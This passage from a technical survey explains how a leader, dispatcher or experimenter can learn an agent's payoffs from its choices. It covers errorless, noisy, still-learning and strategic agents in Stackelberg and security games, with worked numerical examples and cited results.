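By then the company knows that he buys a ticket at p = 0.5996 and rides B for free at 0.6016. It should announce the lower figure, which brings in less than a tenth of a cent below the maximum. If it announced 0.601, he would stop buying tickets, and its average income would fall from about $6.40 to $1.20. A leader that knows the border only approximately therefore has to choose a strategy that it knows will get the response it wants.

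The leader also doesn't need to know about differences in the follower's payoffs that never affect the follower's choices, such as the difference between the ice cream seller's games A and B. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022), which mainly studies followers that make mistakes, makes the same point about payoff terms that depend only on the leader's action.

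A leader who already has a short list of possible followers needs even fewer responses. Letchford and colleagues show that K rounds are enough if the follower is always of the same type, one of K types with known payoffs. The leader plays the best commitment against each type once, works out its expected payoff from each response, and keeps the commitment with the highest payoff. One of these commitments is optimal against the actual type, so the one the leader keeps must be optimal too. The leader may never find out which type it faced, because several of the commitments could do equally well.

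These savings depend on the leader's own payoffs. The company could ignore the free-ride regions because it knew how little they were worth. In the example with 155 million corners, the leader knows from its payoffs that the response it hasn't seen would be worth more than any of the others. A leader can stop searching early only if no undiscovered response could improve much on the payoff it can already get.

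## Agents that make mistakes

The commuter on the trams bought a ticket whenever that was even a cent better for him than riding free. Real people misjudge small differences and sometimes large ones, but they usually make minor mistakes more often than serious ones. The frequency of a mistake can therefore show how serious it is for the agent, which a single perfect choice never does.

### Errors that depend on their cost

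In the quantal response model, an agent picks action j with probability

P(j) = exp(β·u_j) / Σ exp(β·u_k), summed over all actions k on the menu,

where u_j is the expected payoff of action j and β measures how rational the agent is. If β is zero, the agent picks at random. As β grows, the agent comes closer to always playing a best response. The formula also describes an agent who misjudges the value of each action by a random amount, drawn from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, and then picks the action that looks best. Wu and colleagues cite experiments with people that put β between 4 and 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

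With two actions, the probability of a mistake depends only on β and the gap between their payoffs. The courier's gap between centre and harbour was $23.70, or 0.237 in units of $100. If only these two districts are open and there are no bonuses, she picks the harbour by mistake with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.237β)). That is 28% of evenings if β is 4, and 2.2% if β is 16.

These mistakes become more common as the bonus approaches her gap, so the dispatcher has to repeat those questions many more times. Suppose β is 4 and he offers a harbour bonus ten cents below her gap. She goes to the centre on 50.1% of evenings, and he needs about 680,000 evenings to be 95% sure that the district she visits more often is the one she prefers. When she slipped on a tenth of evenings whatever the bonus, asking each question nine times was enough.

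On the other hand, the dispatcher can now learn the size of the gap without offering any bonus. Dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives

ln(P(centre)/P(harbour)) = β × gap.

If the courier goes to the centre on 72% of evenings and β is 4, the logarithm is about 0.95 and the gap is about 0.237. About 120 evenings are enough to estimate the gap to within $10. A courier who never made mistakes would go to the centre every evening, whether the gap was $1 or $90.

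The table shows roughly how many evenings the dispatcher needs to estimate the gap to within $1, with 95% confidence, if he knows β. In the last column, he has already found a bonus close to her gap and keeps offering it.

| β | Evenings at the harbour without a bonus | Evenings needed without a bonus | Evenings needed with a bonus near the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 12,000 | 9,600 |
| 10 | 8.5% | 4,900 | 1,500 |
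| 16 | 2.2% | 7,000 | 600 |
| 40 | 0.008% | 310,000 | 96 |

If he can't offer bonuses, a moderately careless courier is the easiest to learn about, because a very careless one chooses almost at random and a very careful one makes too few mistakes to count. If he can choose the bonus, a more rational courier is always easier to learn about. He can use a rough binary search until the remaining interval is about 1/β long, which is around $6 when β is 16. After that he has to estimate frequencies, and the number of evenings he needs grows as 1/(β²ε²), so another decimal digit takes a hundred times as many.

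### From frequencies to a payoff table

Wu and colleagues use the same logarithm to learn a follower's payoffs in a Stackelberg game. If the leader plays action i with probability x_i, then for any two follower actions j and k,

ln(P(j)/P(k)) = β·Σ x_i (V(i, j) − V(i, k)), summed over the leader's actions i,

where V is the follower's payoff table. This is a linear equation in the unknown payoffs, whereas a best response gives only an inequality. With n follower actions, one commitment gives n − 1 independent equations. The table has m(n − 1) payoff differences to learn, so m commitments are enough if they are linearly independent, meaning that no commitment is a weighted combination of the others. This is the full-rank condition. The number of commitments doesn't depend on how many actions the follower has.

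The simplest way to meet the condition is to play each of the m actions with certainty in turn, and Wu and colleagues call this method PURE. The tram company would keep its inspector on line A for a long time and then on line B. If the commuter's β is 4 with payoffs measured in units of $10, he responds as follows:

| | Inspector on A | Inspector on B |
|---|---|---|
| Rides A without a ticket | 3.1% | 87.5% |
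| Rides B without a ticket | 75.8% | 1.6% |
| Buys a ticket and rides A | 21.1% | 10.9% |

With the inspector on A, ln(75.8/21.1)/4 is 0.32, so riding B for free is worth $3.20 more to him than buying a ticket. The other entries give the remaining differences. The company can then calculate that a perfectly rational version of him would switch at p = 0.52 and p = 0.60, without ever having to announce a probability near either border.

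These percentages are long-run frequencies, and the company sees only one choice a day. Wu and colleagues prove that

m·log(mn/δ)/(ρε²)

responses are enough, up to a constant factor, to recover the payoffs with an average error of ε/β per cell. Here ρ is the smallest probability with which the follower plays any action under the commitments the leader uses. The logarithm turns a relative error of ε in a frequency into an absolute error of about ε in β times a payoff gap. Estimating a frequency of ρ to that relative accuracy takes about 1/(ρε²) observations, because the action turns up only once in 1/ρ rounds. For example, the company needs about 6,000 days with the inspector on B to estimate the 1.6% to within a fifth of its value, and this still leaves an error of about 50 cents in the payoff.

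So the commuter's mistakes don't help the company, which could locate both borders in 16 days if he never made any. Mistakes help in games where a leader who sees only best responses can miss an important action. In the example with 30 leader actions and 32 follower actions, such a leader might have to try 155 million corners. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and β is 4, the follower plays each of his actions at least once in about 1,700 rounds on average, whatever the leader does. The leader can therefore estimate the missed action's payoffs without trying any corners. If β is 16, the guaranteed rate falls to once in 275 million rounds, and the leader can miss the action again.

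Wu and colleagues present their count as both necessary and sufficient, but their lower bound is for estimating the frequencies, and a leader can sometimes avoid very rare responses by choosing other commitments. In their variant PURE-Exp, the leader does this by replacing a commitment with an equal mixture of itself and a random one when nearly all the responses to it are the same.

### Actions that should never occur

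Frequencies also reveal payoffs of actions that are never best, such as the ice cream seller's town square. These can matter a great deal to a leader. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the follower always gets 1 from a good action and 0.9 from a bad one, and the leader's payoffs are:

| | Follower plays the bad action | Follower plays the good action |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's first action | 100 | 0.9 |
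| Leader's second action | −99 | 1.1 |

The leader should always play the second action against a perfect follower, which earns 1.1. But one set of experiments gave an estimate of 7.6 for β, and a follower with that β plays the bad action 32% of the time. The second action therefore loses the leader about 31 on average, while the first earns about 32. The second action is better only if β is above about 69.

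The recovered payoffs are also useful against a follower who makes no mistakes. Wu and colleagues assume that every follower action is best by at least σ under some commitment. The leader starts from the commitment that looks optimal and moves slightly towards the one that makes the desired response best by the widest margin, so that the follower will choose that response. If the payoff errors, now measured by ε, are small enough compared with σ, the leader's loss is at most proportional to ε/σ. The tram company kept just inside the border for the same reason. In its game σ is only about 36 cents, because buying a ticket never beats the better free ride by more than that.

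Wu and colleagues tested their methods on randomly generated games because the data on real people in security settings were confidential, so the tests don't show how well the methods work on people. With ten million responses, the error grew roughly in proportion to the number of leader actions and also grew with the number of follower actions. They also compared ten repeated commitments with 100 to a million random ones, using a million responses in total each time. The ten repeated commitments gave much smaller errors, especially when β was small, because the leader could estimate each set of frequencies more accurately. PURE-Exp improved the results for more rational followers, but it too got worse as β rose further.

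### Three patrol strategies for any number of targets

In security games, a defender can learn a boundedly rational attacker's behaviour from even fewer commitments. *Three Strategies to Success* (Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues, 2016) showed that three are enough. One intended application was protecting wildlife from poachers.

In this model, the attacker's utility for target t depends only on the probability x_t that the defender guards it. In the linear case, this utility is w_t·x_t + c_t, where c_t is the utility when the target is unguarded and w_t is the effect of guarding it. The attacker chooses target t with probability proportional to exp(w_t·x_t + c_t), where w_t and c_t already include β. Adding the same number to every c_t doesn't change these probabilities, so the defender can set one c_t to zero. With n targets, this leaves 2n − 1 unknowns.

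Taking the logarithm gives n − 1 equations per strategy. Two strategies give 2n − 2 equations, which is one too few. Three give 3n − 3, which is enough when n ≥ 2, provided the strategies differ in the right ways. Peng and colleagues' method for a perfectly rational attacker needs about n³L commitments.

The defender still has to keep each strategy in place for many attacks. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, explain that the attacker must choose every target with probability at least ρ, where 1/ρ is polynomial in n. Otherwise the defender can't estimate the frequencies from a polynomial number of attacks. If there are 20 targets, ρ is 1%, the relative error is 10%, the confidence is 95% and the constant in the formula for estimating frequencies is set to 1, the formula gives about 60,000 attacks per strategy. The number also rises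 if the three strategies are too similar. Poachers attack often enough to provide a lot of data, unlike terrorists at an airport.

A defender with only old records has a harder task. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Sinha, Kar and Tambe, 2015) analyses how many recorded attacks it takes to predict an attacker's responses. Wu and colleagues point out that the result guarantees good predictions only for the kinds of patrols in the records, and doesn't ensure that the defender recovers the payoffs. If the defender assumes only that responses change smoothly with the patrols, the number of recorded attacks needed is exponential in the number of actions.

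### When harmful errors never happen

Methods that rely on frequencies need a number of responses that grows as 1/ε². Alanqary and colleagues avoid this growth because their noisy agent never switches from the moderator's recommendation to a worse action. Let φ be the agent's expected gain from switching to another action. The probability of the switch is proportional to exp(βφ) if φ is zero or more, and zero if φ is negative.

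This is enough to distinguish the seller's games A and B. Suppose the moderator recommends the beach and announces that the rival will be there with probability 0.45. The gate is then worth less to the seller than the beach in A but more in B, so she never moves to the gate in A but sometimes does in B.

The moderator doesn't know β, so it ignores how often each switch occurs and uses only whether it occurs at all. It learns an agent's payoffs in three steps:

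1. For each combination of the others' actions, it makes the agent certain that they will play it, and observes which switches occur. This shows whether each switch gains or loses.
2. For each pair of actions, it picks one combination where switching gains and one where switching loses, and mixes them with weights 1 and τ. The agent may switch as long as the gain is at least τ times the loss. A binary search for the largest such τ gives the ratio of the gain to the loss.
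3. It puts the different pairs on a common scale. This is possible because the gain from switching from a to c must equal the gain from a to b plus the gain from b to c.

In the seller's original game with two pitches, moving from the beach to the park gains her 3 if the rival is at the beach and loses her 4 if he is at the park. The search would end at τ = 3/4.

For n agents with at most m actions each and M combinations of actions, this takes

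O(mnM·log(1/ε))

recommendation distributions. The theorem assumes that the game has no weakly dominated actions and no special coincidences among its payoffs, and that every payoff difference between two actions lies between fixed positive limits c and C in size.

However, each distribution requires many draws. To find out whether a switch can occur, the moderator repeats the recommendation until the agent makes the switch, or until it has waited long enough to conclude that the agent never will. Alanqary and colleagues show that

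m·e^(βC)·ln(1/δ)

draws are enough. For four actions, C = 1 and 95% confidence, this is about 650 draws if β is 4 and about 106 million if β is 16. As β tends to infinity, the bound grows without limit, and the agent's behaviour approaches exact best responses, which can't separate games A and B.

The number of draws per distribution doesn't depend on ε, except that a longer search requires higher confidence. This is because the probability of a switch jumps at the border, from zero when the switch is slightly harmful to at least 1/(m·e^(βC)) when it is slightly profitable. In the standard quantal response model, the probability changes smoothly across the border, so the observer has to measure a tiny difference in frequency. The logarithmic count therefore depends on harmful switches never happening. If the seller in game A moved to the gate even once when it was worse for her, the moderator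 would conclude that it was at least as good as the beach and continue the search on the wrong side.

### Errors that follow no formula

An observer may not know how the agent's errors arise at all. The physician might choose badly when she is tired, or whenever a salesman has just visited. Let D_T be the total amount by which her choices over T patients fall short of the best treatments, by her own standards. Sakaue gives the resident a method that needs neither a model of these errors nor any knowledge of D_T. Its regret is

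O(√d + d^(1/4)·√D_T).

If she makes no mistakes, the bound reduces to the √d bound for flawless agents. If she loses 0.01 per patient on average over a million patients, her total shortfall D_T is 10,000. With ten attributes and constants set to 1, the resident's regret relative to her actual choices is then at most about 180. Relative to the best treatments, he could lose about 10,180, which includes her shortfall of 10,000. When the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the bound improves to O(log(d + 1) + √(D_T·log(d + 1))).

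Other methods limit the damage from answers that an adversary may have corrupted. For M-convex menus, Oki and Sakaue allow up to C corrupted choices and bound the regret by order (C + 1)·d log d, even when C is unknown. Paes Leme and colleagues' 2022 method keeps a density over the candidate objectives, updates it after each answer, and takes its centroid. According to Sakaue, the observer's total loss is at most slightly more than a constant close to one times the loss of the best fixed candidate, plus a term of order d log T.

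The same general result gives Sakaue's bound for the seller of one-off items when chance flips each answer with probability q. Let κ = 1 − 2q be the bias, and let E be the expected sum of the sizes of her errors. Correct answers push her estimate in the right direction and flipped ones push it in the wrong direction, so the net effect is (1 − q)E − qE = κE. The flipped answers account for qE, which plays the same part as the physician's total shortfall. Therefore, for some constant c,

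κE ≤ c·(√d + d^(1/4)·√(qE)),

and solving for E gives O(√d/κ²). Sakaue proves that this rate is also necessary, so the total error is Θ(√d/κ²). The method runs in polynomial time and doesn't need to know κ. An earlier bound by Liu and colleagues grew as d²⁵.

The factor 1/κ² is about 1.6 if chance flips 10% of the answers, 25 at 40% and 2,500 at 49%.

Unlike quantal errors, these flips are equally likely for easy and hard questions, so their frequency carries no information about the size of a gap. They only increase the number of answers needed. If the observer can repeat questions, the number of distinct questions still grows only logarithmically in 1/ε. With 40% flips, the dispatcher would have to ask each question about 230 times instead of nine to be as reliable as he was with 10% flips. His search for all four gaps would take about 9,200 evenings instead of 360, but each further halving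 of ε would still add only one question per gap and slightly increase the number of times he repeats each question.

### When the observer has the wrong model

If the dispatcher treats a quantal courier as perfectly rational, he may go wrong on his first question. With β = 4 and equal bonuses, she goes to the harbour on 28% of evenings. If she does so when he asks his first question, he would wrongly conclude that she prefers the harbour and would use every later question to search among gaps of the wrong sign.

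Using the quantal response formula with the wrong β causes a different error. The frequencies determine only β times the gap. If her β is 16 and he assumes 8, he estimates the gap at $47.40 instead of $23.70, and watching for longer only makes him more certain of the wrong figure. He still ranks the districts correctly. Taking β from experiments on other people, as Wu and colleagues suggest, leaves the size of the gap uncertain by a factor of four, because β could be anywhere from 4 to 16. Bonuses solve this problem if the formula is right. Each extra dollar for the harbour changes the logarithm by β/100, so he can calculate both β and the gap by comparing the frequencies under two bonuses.

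More seriously, the agent's errors may not fit the formula at all. Security researchers therefore also developed methods that don't model the attacker. One of these, MATCH, limits the defender's loss from an attacker's mistake to a fixed multiple of the attacker's own loss. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (*Analyzing the effectiveness of adversary modeling in security games*, 2013) report that MATCH had outperformed the leading method based on a behaviour model, even with a significant amount of data, and ask whether such models have any value.

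De Nittis and Trovò describe a model that predicted people's choices better than the standard one. It replaces the attacker's expected payoff with a weighted sum of the reward, the penalty and the probability that the target is guarded. But when researchers fitted this model to data from experiments with people, the weight on guarding was positive every time, which would mean that guards attracted attackers. The participants actually avoided the most heavily guarded targets and mostly attacked those with moderate to very low protection.

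The researchers corrected this by allowing people to misjudge probabilities. In the revised model, attackers underestimate low and medium chances of meeting a guard and overestimate high ones. Prospect theory, the best-known account of how people judge risk, suggests the opposite pattern, so a defender who relied on it would have adjusted the probabilities in the wrong direction.

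## Agents that are still learning or that answer strategically

Binary search assumes that each choice depends only on the current bonuses. But a courier who is still learning the job also reacts to past bonuses, and one who thinks ahead may mislead the dispatcher to get higher bonuses later.

### Old bonuses still affect new answers

Researchers often model a learner as a no-regret agent. The courier's regret after T evenings is how much less she has earned, bonuses included, than she would have by going to the single best district every evening. Zhang and colleagues assume that her regret never exceeds C√T, for some constant C, so her average shortfall per evening is at most C/√T. Several standard learning rules achieve this, including multiplicative weights, in which the agent picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the total that the action would have earned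 so far.

Suppose the centre is the courier's favourite district, worth $23.70 more to her each evening than the harbour. The dispatcher offers a $50 bonus for the harbour for 100 evenings, which puts the harbour's total value to her $2,630 ahead of the centre's. He then cuts the bonus to $12.50. A courier who responded at once would return to the centre, but one who chooses the district with the higher total stays at the harbour for about another 235 evenings, because its lead shrinks by only $11.20 an evening. If the dispatcher assumes she is responding only to the new bonus, he concludes that the gap is below $12.50 and searches the wrong half of the remaining range.

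The courier meets the no-regret condition throughout. She has earned $2,630 more than she would have in the centre, so she can give up that much before she has reason to regret leaving it. Zhang and colleagues point out that if an agent's regret is −K against every action, an observer can infer nothing from its next K or so choices. Repeating each question for longer doesn't necessarily help, because the effect of an offer also lasts longer when the offer does.

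### Balancing the payments

Zhang and colleagues treat the principal and the agent as opponents in a zero-sum game instead of asking separate questions. In each round, the principal sets a payment p(a) between 0 and 2 for each of the m actions, and the payments must add up to m. The agent earns u(a) + p(a), which the principal tries to minimize. Adding a constant to u doesn't change the agent's choices, so we can assume its entries sum to zero. The principal's best strategy is then p(a) = 1 − u(a), which makes every action worth 1 to the agent. Under any other payments, some action would be worth more than 1, and the agent could choose it.

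If only the centre and the harbour are open, the balanced payments are $88.15 for the centre and $111.85 for the harbour, a difference equal to the courier's gap of $23.70.

The dispatcher can approach these payments without knowing her utilities. He starts by offering $100 for each district. After every evening, he lowers the payment for the district she chose by a small step and spreads the same amount equally over all the districts. If he is paying too much for the centre, she eventually goes there more often and its payment falls. The payments on any one evening may be far from balanced, because she reacts late. But their average over all evenings approaches the balanced payments, so minus the average is an estimate of her utilities. The proof has three steps:

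1. The dispatcher's rule is itself a no-regret method. If he had used the balanced payments every evening, the courier would have earned 1 each time. Her actual average is therefore at most 1 + R/T, where R is his own regret, which is of order √(mT).
2. The courier's regret is at most C√T, so no single district would have earned her more than C/√T above her actual average. For every district, u(a) plus the average payment is therefore at most 1 + R/T + C/√T.
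3. Across the m districts, these sums average exactly 1. If none of them is far above 1, none can be far below it either.

The resulting error is at most about m(√m + C)/√T, so O((m³ + C²m²)/ε²) rounds are enough. With the constants set to 1, five districts, C = 1 and an error of $1 require 1.5 million evenings, and each evening costs around $100.

With several agents, the principal studies one agent at a time and pays the others to hold their actions fixed. But an agent could build up a large negative regret before its own turn came, and its behaviour would then reveal nothing for a long time. The principal therefore also sends signals. Each signal either recommends an action, which the principal will pay for, or marks the agent as the one under study. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent's regret stays below C√T for each signal separately, as it would if the agent ran a separate copy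 of its learning rule for each one. Ignoring a recommendation costs at least 1, so an agent can ignore each one at most C√T times. With n agents and M combinations of actions, the number of rounds is at most of order

(nm³M³ + n⁴m⁴M²C²)/ε².

For two couriers and five districts, this is about 100 billion rounds at ε = 0.01, again with the constants set to 1.

The first version of the paper also covers agents who respond at once but may be uncertain about each other. These agents may play any action that survives repeated removal of dominated actions, which are actions that are worse than some other action or mixture of actions whatever the others do. Binary search still works because paying an agent 2 for an action eliminates all the agent's other actions. The number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε), so the slower rate for no-regret agents comes from their delayed and imperfect responses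 to payments, not from uncertainty about what the others will do.

### Acting on the wrong utilities

No method can avoid the factor 1/ε². To prove this, Zhang and colleagues consider an agent with utilities U who acts as if they were U + Z, where every entry of Z is between 0 and ε. The agent's learning rule uses up half of the allowed regret, (C/2)√T. Acting on the wrong utilities costs at most another ε per round. The total stays within the limit as long as

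(C/2)√T + εT ≤ C√T, or T ≤ C²/(4ε²).

Until then, the principal can't tell this agent from one whose utilities really are U + Z. This lasts 2,500 rounds when C = 1 and ε = 0.01. If the agent responded at once, about seven binary-search questions per action would be enough.

The proof is slightly incomplete, because one estimate halfway between U and U + Z is within ε of both. We can fix this without changing the count. Suppose the courier always acts as if her gap were exactly $23.70, when her true gap is up to $2 higher or lower. She then loses at most $2 an evening, which is 2ε in units of $100. Her total loss of at most 2εT is within the limit of C√T for up to C²/(4ε²) evenings. An estimate that is accurate to ε in every cell can be wrong about a gap by at most 2ε. In fewer than 2,500 evenings, the courier can be wrong by slightly more than $2 in either direction and stay within the limit,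 so no single estimate is accurate enough for both cases.

This courier behaves perfectly regularly, but the dispatcher knows only a limit on her regret, and many different utilities are consistent with that limit. The bound on the observer's learning speed therefore doesn't rule out faster learning by an observer who knows the agent's exact learning rule.

### Starting again for every test

Binary search can still work if the agent learns from scratch for each payment tested. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, the principal gives each test its own context, such as a separate screen in the courier's app. The agent learns separately in each context, so regret from earlier tests doesn't carry over.

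The principal offers the same payment for N = 16C²/g² rounds, where g is a safety margin. If the payment is at least g above the gap, each round in which the agent avoids the action costs it at least g. Its total regret is at most C√N, so it avoids the action in at most C√N/g = N/4 rounds and takes it at least three-quarters of the time. If the payment is at least g below the gap, the agent takes the action at most a quarter of the time.

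A payment closer to the gap may give an unclear result, so the principal tests two payments, a quarter and three-quarters of the way along the remaining interval, and sets g to a quarter of the interval's length. The gap is then at least g away from at least one of the two payments. For example, if the dispatcher knows only that the courier's gap is between $0 and $100, he tests $25 and $75 for 256 evenings each, with C = 1. At $75 she goes to the harbour on at least 192 evenings. At $25, which is $1.30 from her gap, she might go on any number of evenings.

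The tests get longer as the interval shrinks. With a single agent, the total is O(mC²/ε²) rounds, compared with a bound of order m³/ε² for the balancing method when C is small. With n agents, it is O(Mn³C²/ε²). For two couriers and five districts, with the constants set to 1, this bound is about 50,000 times smaller than that of Zhang and colleagues, but the actual constants are large. At ε = 0.01, the proof's upper bound for one district is about 17 million evenings.

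Separate contexts are also a strong assumption about people. A real courier would probably remember the old harbour bonuses, whatever her screen looked like.

The method extends to games where players move several times, such as poker. The principal sees only the moves that the players actually make, and tries to learn what each action would be worth at each decision point if everyone otherwise followed a given plan. This creates two new difficulties:

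- Some decision points come up rarely. If the rarest one comes up with probability ρ, the number of games needed grows as 1/ρ² in the upper bound and at least as 1/ρ in the lower bound.
- Opponents may plan to depart from the prescribed moves in parts of the game that play never reaches. This affects what the agent would have earned by playing differently, but the principal can't see it. The principal therefore promises to pay the agent more if an opponent departs from the plan, so that such departures can't make the action under test less attractive.

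The principal needs about Jn²/(ρ²ε²) games, ignoring logarithmic factors, where J is the number of combinations of plan, player, decision point and action. If two players each have ten two-way decisions, there are about a million pairs of complete plans, so J can reach about 42 million. The lower bound on the number of games also grows almost in proportion to J, so learning the whole table is practical only for small games.

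The principal in both papers learns the agents' utilities to steer the agents towards outcomes it prefers. Zhang and colleagues show that a principal that initially knows nothing about the utilities can, after T rounds, bring its average payoff to within order T^(−1/4) of the best achievable, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the game. After a million rounds, T^(−1/4) is about 0.03.

### Watching a learner without paying

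Often an observer can't pay the agent or send it signals. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers an observer who only watches, such as a streaming service whose user is still finding out which films she likes. In the paper's simplest model, the agent's options never change and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

If the user is a no-regret agent, the service can make good recommendations by suggesting whatever she chose last time. Its total shortfall is then at most 1 more than hers, so if hers is 100 over 10,000 films, the service's is at most 101.

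But the service may never learn her rewards. Suppose she watches thrillers every evening from the start. Thrillers might be worth 1 to her and everything else 0, or she might like all genres equally. She has no regret in either case, and any estimate is substantially wrong in at least one of them, so the total error grows in proportion to T. An agent who already knew what she liked would reveal no more from the same unchanging menu, so this result has little to do with learning.

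Abdel Sadek and colleagues also study a learner who makes quantal errors. She chooses according to her current estimates of the rewards, which approach the true rewards over time. The observer calculates the rewards from the frequencies of her choices so far, as if she had always known the true rewards. If her own errors add up to about √T over T rounds, the observer's errors also add up to about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The observer's average error then falls to ε after about 1/ε² rounds. The observer needs many more rounds to understand a slower learner. If her errors add up to T^0.8, for example, the same bound gives about 1/ε⁵ rounds.

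The observer also has to know β, the agent's degree of rationality. The bound rises if the agent chooses some actions very rarely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether their bounds are the best possible.

Sakaue's bound for errors that follow no formula also applies to a physician who is still learning, if the menus vary and the observer only wants to make good recommendations.

### Followers who remember every commitment

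In *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025) study a leader facing a learning follower whose payoffs the leader doesn't know. The follower responds to the leader's average strategy so far, and the paper focuses on the case where this response is an exact best response.

For the tram company, this would be a commuter who ignores tomorrow's announcement and goes by the average of all past ones. To see how he responds to a new value of p, the company has to move the whole average. Suppose the average was 0.2 over the first ten days. Raising it to 0.8 takes 30 days of announcing p = 1, and bringing it back to 0.2 takes another 120 days of announcing p = 0. Each switch quadruples the total number of days, so after ten switches the total is about ten million.

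Small changes in the average take much less time. The company's search for the commuter's borders began with 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. The company can produce these averages on four successive days by announcing 0.5, 1, 0.375 and 0.375. A search for a single border therefore needs hardly any extra time, as long as the commuter responds exactly to the average.

A leader with many actions may have to compare commitments that are far apart. According to Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, Brown and colleagues proved in 2024 that even approximating the leader's best payoff against such followers can take a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the follower's number of actions.

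Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore look for a commitment that no small change would improve by much. Their algorithm moves the average in small steps and finds the neighbouring best-response regions one by one. The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of actions but exponential in 1/ε, where ε limits how quickly the leader's payoff could still improve nearby. They prove that no algorithm can avoid the exponential growth. If the number of rounds grows as a fixed number to the power 1/ε, halving ε squares the number of rounds, whereas halving the error in an ordinary binary search adds one question.

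A commitment that is better than its neighbours may still be far worse than the best one overall. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that in security games, however, such a commitment is as good for the leader as the best one. The ability to pay can also make a large difference. The balancing method learns the utilities of a single agent who uses multiplicative weights, one of the rules that respond to average past play. The number of rounds it needs is polynomial in the agent's number of actions.

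### Making it unprofitable to mislead

How much a courier gains by misleading the dispatcher depends on how soon her answer affects the bonuses and how much she discounts future income.

Suppose each evening's delay makes a payment worth 10% less to her, and misleading the dispatcher can raise her income by at most $100 an evening. If he waits D evenings before using her answer, misleading him is worth at most

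$100 × 0.9^D / (1 − 0.9) = $1,000 × 0.9^D

to her tonight. After 88 evenings, this is less than ten cents. She then has a reason to answer wrongly only if the bonus is within ten cents of her gap, and such an answer shifts his final estimate by only about ten cents.

With ten questions, the search takes about 880 evenings instead of ten. The dispatcher can ask about other districts while waiting, as long as the courier's answers about one district don't affect the bonuses for another. In general, if delaying a payment by one round multiplies its value to the agent by γ, the wait per question is about log(1/(ε(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ) rounds. The total is still polylogarithmic in 1/ε, but it rises steeply as the agent becomes more patient. With γ = 0.99, the wait is about 1,150 evenings per question. If the courier doesn't discount the future at all, waiting may not help.

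The delay turns the agent's answers into approximate best responses, which are wrong only when the options are almost equally good. Haghtalab and colleagues used approximate best responses in 2022 to learn from non-myopic followers in general games, according to Ananthakrishnan and colleagues.

A laboratory session may last only an hour, so the experimenter can't rely on discounting to keep subjects honest. Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, look for questions and payments that leave subjects with little or no reason to lie. Economists' rules against deception make this harder, because subjects are supposed to know how the experiment works.

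In an example adapted from theirs, a subject thinks there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. In each of two rounds she has $1 to spend on rain tickets, which pay $1 if it rains, and dry tickets, which pay $1 if it doesn't. A coin toss will decide which round counts. Both tickets cost $1 at first. If she honestly buys a dry ticket, the experimenter tests her belief by raising the price of dry tickets to $1.33 and cutting the price of rain tickets to 67 cents. She can then afford only three-quarters of a dry ticket, and her expected payment is 61 cents. If she buys a rain ticket first, the prices move the other way and she can afford one and a half dry tickets. Her expected payment rises to 67.5 cents, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that she expects rain.

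In another common experiment, the subject chooses between a lottery and a sure amount, which the experimenter raises until she accepts it. Suppose the lottery pays $1 or nothing on a coin toss, and the experimenter pays her for one of her choices, picked at random. She then gains by holding out for more than the lottery is worth to her. Echenique and Prasad show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the experimenter can calculate the lottery's true value to her from the amount she accepts.

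This correction works only if subjects hold out for different amounts, and they may not. Suppose the offers rise one cent at a time, each question asked is equally likely to count, and each subject's utility is some power of the amount she receives. Then everyone who values the lottery at 25 cents or more does best by waiting for the full dollar, so the experimenter can't tell these subjects apart.

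Echenique and Prasad also give a payment scheme that depends only on the subject's final decision. It gives her an incentive to answer honestly in a binary search, which finds the lottery's value to within ε in O(log(1/ε)) questions. An older rule by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak shows how payments can encourage honest answers. After the search, the experimenter draws an amount at random between $0 and $1. The subject receives that amount if it is above the value implied by her answers, and otherwise plays the lottery. Since the amount is random, lying can't raise it and can only give her the option she likes less.

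Under this rule, however, small lies cost the subject almost nothing. If she overstates the value by ten cents, she gets the wrong option in one draw out of ten and then loses five cents on average, so the lie costs her half a cent. Overstating it by one cent costs her a two-hundredth of a cent. Her incentive to answer precisely therefore shrinks as the experimenter seeks a more precise estimate.

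For beliefs about n possible events, Echenique and Prasad use the spherical scoring rule. It pays the probability that the subject gave to the event that happened, divided by the square root of the sum of the squares of all her stated probabilities. The subject who expects rain with probability 30% earns 76.2 cents on average if she reports 30%, 75.2 cents if she reports 20%, and 70.7 cents if she reports 50%. Their algorithm asks on the order of

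n^(3/2)·log n·max(log(n/ε), log(1/τ))

questions. With high probability, it then learns an honest subject's beliefs to within ε, and no subject can gain more than τ by lying. For ten events and ε = τ = 0.01, this is about 500 questions with natural logarithms and the constants set to 1. For more general preferences, the number of questions their method needs can be exponential in the number of unknown parameters.

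The limit τ applies only to what a subject can gain within the experiment, but she may have other reasons to lie. If she believes the chance of rain is 30%, reporting 20% costs her only one cent under the scoring rule, so even a weak reason to hide her belief could make the estimate wrong by ten percentage points.
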